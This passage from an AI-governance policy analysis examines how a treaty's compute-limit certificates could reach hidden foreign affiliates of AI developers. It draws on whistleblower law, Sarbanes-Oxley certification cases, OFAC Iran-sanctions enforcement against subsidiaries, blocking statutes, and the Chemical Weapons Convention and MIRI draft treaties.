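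But even a bank that asks few questions when it opens an account records every payment. An inspector with legal powers can request the records of N's account, see who sent the money, and then do the same at the sender's bank. A payment of tens of millions of dollars to a start-up without revenue is much easier to notice than a bribe, but it may also have a plausible honest explanation, since investors routinely put such sums into AI companies. The records show who paid, but the terms of the payment may appear only in a private agreement.

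Chip records can show that a little-known company controls a great deal of computing power, as with Megaspeed, but not who uses it. They are therefore best for choosing which companies to investigate. An inspector who began with ownership would have to search millions of companies, while at most a few thousand customers worldwide could rent enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations in a reasonable time.

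### Employees, and the law that protects them

Employees may know things that no record shows. N's engineers would probably notice if their training code came from P, or if someone at P decided when to stop the run. They would also know how much they could lose by saying so, and whether the law protects them can depend on which company in a group employs them.

For eight years, American securities law did not clearly protect whistleblowers at subsidiaries. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected securities fraud and certain other offences. Its original text forbade retaliation by listed companies and their officers, employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents, but did not mention subsidiaries. Labor Department judges often dismissed complaints from a subsidiary's staff unless the staff could show that the subsidiary had acted as the parent's agent. The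 parent's officers were certifying accounts that included the subsidiary's figures, while the people who compiled those figures could be fired for challenging them.

In 2010 Congress extended Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection to employees of any subsidiary or affiliate whose financial information appears in the listed company's consolidated accounts. The following year, in *Johnson v. Siemens Building Technologies*, the Labor Department's review board held that the change only clarified the law, so it applied to pending cases. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the protection also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors.

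Whistleblower protection still has two gaps that matter for AI. First, the 2010 wording does not cover a venture that the parent leaves out of its accounts, as Meta does with Hyperion, although the venture's staff might qualify as a contractor's employees. Second, employees abroad may have no protection. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a federal appeals court rejected the claim of an Argentine who worked for the company's Latin American subsidiaries and had reported inflated sales there. Congress did not address whether the law applies abroad when it added subsidiaries, so F's staff could be in the same position.

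California's SB 53 is narrower still. It forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Its whistleblower provisions, unlike its revenue test, do not mention affiliates. An accountant at a frontier developer who notices payments from a hidden parent is therefore not covered, and neither is anyone at a sister company that has trained no models.

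California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting employees of any company who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. New York's RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower clause, so staff there would rely on the state's general labour law. Because that law covers reports about the employer's own conduct, an employee of F who reported P might have a weaker claim.

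These general laws mostly protect people who report a suspected violation or a danger to the public. If a certificate covers only P, an engineer at F who reveals F's training run may be reporting something lawful, and so may be unprotected just when the information is most useful. A treaty could protect anyone who reports training compute to the agency, whichever company employs them and whether or not the run broke a limit. It could also offer rewards, as the SEC does by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

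### What an inspector could have learned about N

Suppose N rents computers in a member state, and the data centre's report on its large customers has already revealed the run. The data centre's file would list N's name, its bank and the engineers who had accounts on the machines.

If N is registered in Britain, the inspector would find the former employee's verified name and could discover from tax or pension records that he used to work for P. If N is a Delaware company, the federal ownership database would probably contain nothing, and the provider that set up the company might never have asked for a passport, so the inspector would have to get the owner's name from N's bank.

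N's bank records would also show where the $280 million came from. If P lent the money directly, the inspector would link N to P within weeks. If the money passed through several lenders, the inspector would need a separate request for each, and might be unable to trace it past a lender in a non-party state.

A complete trail would prove that P paid for N's training, but P could call the payment an investment. To show that N was a front, the inspector would need evidence that P chose what to train or received the model. That evidence would be in messages, the history of the training code and the memories of N's engineers, who would be more likely to talk if the law protected them. The former employee could truthfully say he owned the shares, and an unwritten promise to hand over the model might leave no trace until he kept it.

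If N trained a model in a non-party state, at a data centre that reported to nobody, the inspector would have no reason to look for N. P's certificate would not mention N, and any register entry would look like that of any other small company. Only an intelligence agency, a leak or one of the engineers could reveal the run, possibly after P had the weights.

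## Can a signer answer for affiliates in other countries?

Even after finding a hidden affiliate, prosecutors must show that P's officer knew enough for the signature to be a crime, and they may need evidence from a country that refuses to hand it over. The United States has experience with both problems. It has required executives to certify company accounts since 2002, and it has penalized parent companies for their foreign subsidiaries' sales to Iran.

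### Signing upward

No executive can inspect every unit of a large group, so many companies ask the head of each unit to sign a statement to the officers above, a practice lawyers call sub-certification. For example, F's general manager might certify to P each quarter how many operations F had used on each model, and P's officer would rely on that statement when signing for the group.

*One More Anniversary* (Lynn, 2022) explains that neither the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nor the SEC's rules require sub-certificates, in which subordinates confirm in writing that a report is right. Lynn, who used to work at the SEC, notes that sub-certificates also protect the executive who certifies the report. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the report was wrong, which is harder if subordinates had confirmed it. More specific sub-certificates give better protection. Some people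 therefore see them as a way for executives to pass responsibility down.

A detailed form would give P's officer better information if F's manager answered honestly, and a better defence if F's manager lied. The statute's standard of knowledge determines how much the officer has to do beyond collecting forms. Both levels of the criminal offence in *18 USC 1350* (2002), the Sarbanes-Oxley penalty provision, apply only to an officer who knew that the report fell short.

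A signer who avoids learning the facts may still be liable, because American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness is easier to prove, since it covers anyone who is aware of a serious risk and ignores it. A law-journal article, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, urged Congress to adopt recklessness as the standard for certificates. A duty to inquire goes further, because the law lists the checks a signer must make, and skipping them is an offence whatever the signer believed.

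The table applies these standards to an officer who certifies that P's group stayed within the limit when its foreign subsidiaries had exceeded it.

| What the officer did | Actual knowledge | Wilful blindness | Recklessness | Duty to inquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the subsidiaries' logs and signed anyway | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Strongly suspected the truth and told staff not to forward the logs | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
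| Noticed warning signs and signed without following them up | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Never thought about the subsidiaries | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Made the required checks, and the subsidiaries' managers deceived them | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

### Three subsidiaries that lied to their parents

A subsidiary's assurances to its parent can be unreliable. Under a 2012 law, a US parent can owe a civil penalty when a foreign company it owns or controls knowingly deals with Iran. Subsidiaries of three American companies sold to Iran against their parents' orders, and the subsidiaries' managers hid the sales.

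Kollmorgen, a Virginia company, took control of the Turkish firm Elsim in early 2013. Outside lawyers and auditors it had hired beforehand found that Elsim had customers in Iran. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for February 7, 2019* (2019), Kollmorgen then blocked those customers, searched Elsim's customer database repeatedly, trained the staff in person and set up an ethics hotline. It also required Elsim's senior managers to certify every quarter that nothing was going to Iran.

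For two years the managers signed these certificates while sending technicians to Iran. They threatened to fire employees who refused to go, and told those who went to record the trips as holidays. An employee exposed this in October 2015 by complaining through the hotline, and the managers then tried to delete the emails. Kollmorgen reported everything to OFAC, which still imposed a penalty. In *Foreign Subsidiary Trading with Iran*, the law firm Steptoe treated the case as a sign that OFAC does enforce strict liability.

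The toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker checked less. In 2013 it bought 60% of a Chinese manufacturer, Jiangsu Guoqiang Tools (GQ). It had discovered that GQ exported to Iran, and it made stopping those sales a condition of the purchase. GQ's senior managers attested in writing that they would stop. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with the company records that the first new sale to Iran began eight days after the acquisition.

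GQ sold through six trading companies in China and the United Arab Emirates and told customers to keep the word "Iran" off documents. But the parent's later investigation found 16 exports whose bills of lading still gave an Iranian delivery address, although GQ had also made false versions for at least six. An auditor who had sampled the shipping papers might well have caught this. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for March 27, 2019* (2019) faulted Stanley Black & Decker for having no procedure to monitor or audit GQ.

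Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, indirectly owned all of Iscar Turkey, which sells cutting tools. Iscar Turkey's general manager expected governments to lift the sanctions on Iran and wanted a foothold there before they did. OFAC (2020) describes how he and his staff used private email accounts, invented customer names, falsely reassured compliance staff who asked questions and faked evidence of a training session. Some of Berkshire's other subsidiaries received emails that pointed to Iran, but only one objected. An anonymous tip ended the scheme in January 2016.

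| Parent and subsidiary | What the subsidiary's managers gave the parent | What the parent checked | Value of the dealings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kollmorgen and Elsim | False quarterly certificates | The customer database, before and after the purchase | $14,867 | $13,381 |
| Stanley Black & Decker and GQ | Written undertakings to stop | Sales before the purchase, but nothing systematic afterwards | $3,201,648 | $1,869,144 |
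| Berkshire Hathaway and Iscar Turkey | False assurances and faked proof of training | Answers to compliance inquiries | $383,443 | $4,144,651 |

All three parents reported themselves, so the cases can't show how often sub-certificates are false. They do show that a manager willing to break the rule is also willing to sign the form. In the two cases where OFAC explained how the parent found out, it was through a tip or complaint.

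A training run would be harder to hide from a parent than a servicing trip to Iran. Elsim's dealings came to less than $15,000 over two years, while renting enough computers for F's run of 0.9 × 10^26 operations would cost about $126 million at $2 per chip-hour. P leases the data centre, and its officer could compare F's logs with the site's electricity use and the hours on the invoices. A duty to inquire should require this check, because the comparison does not depend on F's managers telling the truth.

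The cases also suggest separate penalties for companies and individuals. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with Berkshire attributed the worst conduct to its subsidiaries, "but not Berkshire itself", yet Berkshire paid nearly 11 times the value of the sales. No American executive faced charges. OFAC instead sanctioned Elsim's responsible manager, Evren Kayakiran, under an order that restricts dealings with Americans and entry to the United States. A treaty could likewise hold the parent company strictly liable and limit criminal liability to people who lied or failed to check.

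The Berkshire and Stanley Black & Decker settlements also required a senior executive of each company to certify every year for five years that the promised compliance measures were still in place. As under section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, the executive answers for a system that head office can inspect.

### Richard Scrushy and the enforcement record

The first chief executive charged with false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley was Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, an Alabama-based chain of rehabilitation hospitals. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. According to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*, 15 former executives pleaded guilty, and five former finance chiefs testified against him.

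In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Scrushy on every count. CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reported that observers had considered the case among the strongest against a chief executive. The defence had blamed the fraud on his aides, including all five finance chiefs, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Scrushy found not guilty* (2005).

Two of the executives who pleaded guilty, William Owens and Weston Smith, did admit to breaking the certification law, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2004). Scrushy fared worse in civil proceedings, where the standard of proof is lower. He settled with the SEC for $81 million in 2007, and two years later a court held him liable for $2.88 billion, as JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009) reported.

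One jury's verdict is limited evidence, but the defence would suit an officer blamed for an affiliate. Scrushy's accusers had worked closely with him, whereas P's officer might never have met F's managers, who would have reasons to shift the blame and might refuse to travel to a trial. The officer could also show the jury the managers' signed assurances. A charge of failing to make the required checks would avoid much of this difficulty, because the evidence would be the officer's own files and the jury would not have to decide which executive to believe.

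The SEC can bring a civil case over a section 302 certificate for mere negligence, but *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) found that it seldom does, and almost never against executives of the largest companies. Their summary of the paper on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) counts fewer than two dozen certification cases against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024, while the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2024 alone. In more than 20 years, the SEC had never brought a case based solely on a negligent certificate.

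The SEC usually charges false certification alongside fraud, so the count may be low partly because the SEC had a more serious charge available. Careful executives may also have prevented some false reports. But a treaty agency could not rely on fraud law, because secretly training a model need not defraud anyone. Its members would have to commit to prosecuting false certificates even without a fraud charge.

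Officers can face personal consequences for a subsidiary's misconduct even when they aren't accused of knowing about it. A Brazilian subsidiary of Nature's Sunshine Products, an American supplement maker, paid customs officials in cash to let unregistered products into the country, and falsified its books. According to the SEC's *Nature's Sunshine Products, Inc., Douglas Faggioli and Craig D. Huff* (2009), the chief executive and the former finance chief each agreed to pay $25,000 as "control persons", without admitting the allegations. The D&O Diary's *New Exposure for Corporate Officials* (2009) criticized the case because the SEC had not alleged that either man took part in or knew of the payments. It also criticized the SEC for trying to recover pay from the chief executive of CSK Auto, a car-parts retailer that had restated its accounts, without alleging that he was involved.

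These penalties are a more plausible way than prison to make a signer answer for a foreign affiliate's secrets. Under a treaty, P's officer could lose a year's bonus whenever the group's certificate proved false, and face prison only for lying or skipping the checks. The risk of losing the bonus would also give the officer a reason to check more than the minimum.

### Halliburton's Cayman company and the law that followed

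The Iran cases arose because Congress changed who answers for a foreign subsidiary. President Clinton barred Americans from most business with Iran in 1995, but the ban generally did not cover a subsidiary incorporated abroad, as long as it acted independently and no American approved or assisted its Iranian work. Halliburton Products and Services, which did Halliburton's work in Iran, was registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Dubai. In 2004 the television programme *60 Minutes* visited its Cayman address and found a bank that forwarded the company's post to Halliburton in Houston.

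If the subsidiary really made its own decisions, the arrangement was legal. Federal prosecutors investigated but do not appear to have brought charges. Halliburton announced in 2005 that it would take on no new work in Iran and left about two years later. Its signer would have been in a similar position to P's officer, because a certificate that Halliburton itself did no business in Iran could have been true throughout.

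Section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012 closed this route. It forbids a foreign entity that a US person owns or controls from knowingly doing business with Iran that would be illegal for the US person, and makes the parent liable for the civil penalty. Under OFAC's regulations, ownership or control means holding at least half of the equity by vote or value, holding a majority of the board seats, or otherwise controlling the entity's actions, policies or personnel decisions. Those tests would clearly cover F. They would probably cover J too, although P might argue otherwise because of the outsiders' vetoes.

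Section 219 of the same Act comes closer to a certificate that covers affiliates. Companies that file reports with the SEC must disclose certain Iranian dealings by themselves or any affiliate, however small the sums, and their chief executives and finance chiefs certify the reports. The duty covers companies under the same owner as well as subsidiaries. For example, companies owned by the investment firm Blackstone reported small Iranian dealings by Travelport, a travel-booking business that Blackstone also owned. Such reporting works when the common owner shares the information, which it has little reason to do if the affiliate is secretly breaking a limit.

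Section 218 also let parents avoid the penalty by selling a subsidiary, or ending business with it, within 180 days. That made sense for sanctions, since the American company would no longer profit from the subsidiary's trade with Iran. For AI, a similar exit could make things worse. If P sold F, F would keep its engineers, chips and half-trained model, and nobody in a member state would have to certify anything about them. A treaty should let P leave only after it has secured the chips and the model weights.

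Like the Affiliates Rule, section 218 proved easy to suspend. OFAC licensed foreign subsidiaries to trade with Iran in January 2016, when the nuclear deal took effect, and withdrew the licence in 2018. Morrison Foerster's *Lessons Learned from OFAC's 2020 Enforcement Actions* explains that Keysight, an American electronics company, incurred a $473,000 penalty over sales during that period. Its Finnish subsidiary was free to deal with Iran but sold goods of American origin, which the sanctions still covered. The restriction on the goods still applied while the one on the subsidiary was suspended, which is an argument for attaching part of an AI treaty's duties to the chips.

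### When the host country objects

A country may object to another government giving orders to companies on its soil. In 1965 the US Treasury told the American truck-trailer maker Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from delivering trailers bound for China. Fruehauf owned two-thirds of the subsidiary, but the French minority directors persuaded a commercial court to appoint a temporary administrator to carry out the contract, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment. P owns 60% of F, and F's outside shareholders could try the same thing if P ordered F to abandon a profitable training run.

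Governments have since written such objections into blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey specified foreign laws. The European Union adopted one in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the EU added the 2012 Act that contains section 218 to the list of laws it blocks. A US company's French subsidiary could therefore break American law by selling to Iran, or European law by refusing to sell because American law forbade it.

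In 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary removed Cuban-made pyjamas from its shelves to comply with the American embargo. When the Canadian government began investigating whether this broke Canada's blocking law, the subsidiary put them back on sale.

Blocking statutes are hard to enforce because a company can usually give a commercial reason for turning business down. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), after the German telephone company cancelled the Iranian bank's contracts. It held that a company need not give reasons for ending a contract, but that if the evidence suggests it was obeying a blocked American law, it must prove otherwise. The court also told judges to weigh the company's potential losses, and Telekom Deutschland's group earned about half of its revenue in the United States.

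Secrecy laws protect information in a similar way. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Swiss criminal law punishes anyone who carries out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, which could apply to an inspector collecting evidence. American courts do not accept such laws as an automatic excuse for withholding evidence. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French blocking statute did not prevent American judges from ordering French companies to produce evidence.

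But an order to P is useful only if P can get the logs. When the United States demanded the names of American clients of the Swiss bank UBS, the Swiss government threatened to stop the bank from handing them over. In a 2009 settlement between the two governments, Switzerland agreed to process requests on about 4,450 accounts. A treaty could settle such disputes in advance by requiring its members to lift secrecy for training records, but that would not help with records in a non-party state.

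### What a treaty can require of companies and citizens

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, has a well-tested clause on private conduct. Article VII requires each member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to make violations a crime. Members must also apply these laws to their own nationals anywhere in the world.

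The part about conduct abroad covers only "natural persons" (human beings). If P sent citizens of a member state to work at F, a clause like this would make it a crime for them to take part in a forbidden run, and police could arrest them when they came home. F would not be covered, because international law ordinarily gives a company the nationality of the country where it was incorporated. Its local engineers would not be covered either. A parent's home state can still regulate the parent, which is why section 218 penalizes the parent.

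The Convention also uses trade to influence non-members. Members may not send them the most dangerous chemicals, and before supplying some less dangerous ones, they must get a certificate from the recipient's government stating the end use and the users. An AI treaty could similarly bar members from exporting chips without a certificate from the government of the state where F operates. The chemical rule benefits from having only four countries outside the Convention, whereas an AI treaty would probably begin with many more.

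Drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rely more heavily on states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft bars each member from permitting "any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the limits. It does not define which entities fall within a state's jurisdiction, or mention parents and subsidiaries. P clearly falls within its home state's jurisdiction but F probably does not, so P's home state could keep this promise while F trained above the limits.

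The annotated draft also bars members from assisting banned research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, in a post about the institute's later agreement, describes "do-not-assist" duties that "travel with people and organizations" and would stop them enabling banned research anywhere. Such duties would cover P's payments to F. But the annotated draft's sentence on assistance begins "No Party shall", so it binds governments, and it concerns research into better methods. A parent that paid for a very large run using known methods would not clearly fall under it. The clause should explicitly cover training above the limit and require each member to impose the duty on its companies and citizens.

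The annotated draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-party states or to "entities outside a Party State", so P could not lawfully equip F without the treaty agency's approval. The MIRI team expects non-parties' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete, and proposes banning imports of AI services developed in non-party countries. The ban would make J's finished model much less valuable to P, since P could not openly sell access to it at home.

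If a non-party actor still pursued superintelligence, the draft would allow members to take "Protective Actions". Members should normally try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. They could then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by force. Scher and colleagues also reserve disruption for cases where export controls and ordinary pressure fail. Such measures might stop F when no court could, but they are poorly suited to a dispute about 0.9 × 10^26 operations and a missing log. An officer's certificate could be useful in the large gap the drafts leave between sanctions and sabotage.

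### What remains of P's certificate

F and J are in a non-party state, but P's officer signs in a member state. A false statement there is an ordinary domestic crime, even if the facts it conceals are abroad, so prosecutors need no authority over F or J. They still need evidence. The table lists four statements a certificate might contain and where a prosecutor would look for proof.

| Statement | Is it true in the worked example? | Where the evidence is |
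|---|---|---|
| P trained no model above the limit | Yes | P's own records |
| P and the entities it controls together trained no model above the limit | No, if P controls J | F's and J's logs, in the non-party state |
| P did not pay for, supply, staff or direct training that took any model above the limit, and did not receive such a model | No, since P leases the computers to F and J | Mostly P's accounts, leases and messages |
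| P obtained F's and J's logs and compared them with the data centre's records | Only if the officer did it | P's compliance files |

The second statement, the group certificate, depends most on foreign cooperation. If the host country forbade F to release its logs, the officer might be genuinely unable to confirm the total and would have to sign a qualified certificate. P could still cut off F's money and computers, and a treaty could require this within a fixed period after a refusal. An officer who had secretly welcomed the secrecy law would then have to explain any continued support for F.

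The third and fourth statements hold up better because they concern P's own conduct. The lease, the budget and the instructions to staff would all be evidence in P's home country if P's officer had planned the relay between F and J. An officer who made the required checks but was deceived by F's managers would have a defence, though P would still owe the civil penalty. But if F raised its own money, rented computers from a local supplier and kept its model, P might have nothing to hide except its 60% stake in F.

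P's officer could also move to the non-party state before investigators found the lie. The member state would then need that government to extradite the officer, and the government would have no treaty duty to do so. If P moved its headquarters there too, the member states would lose the ultimate parent's signature and would have to rely on one from P's highest remaining company on their territory.
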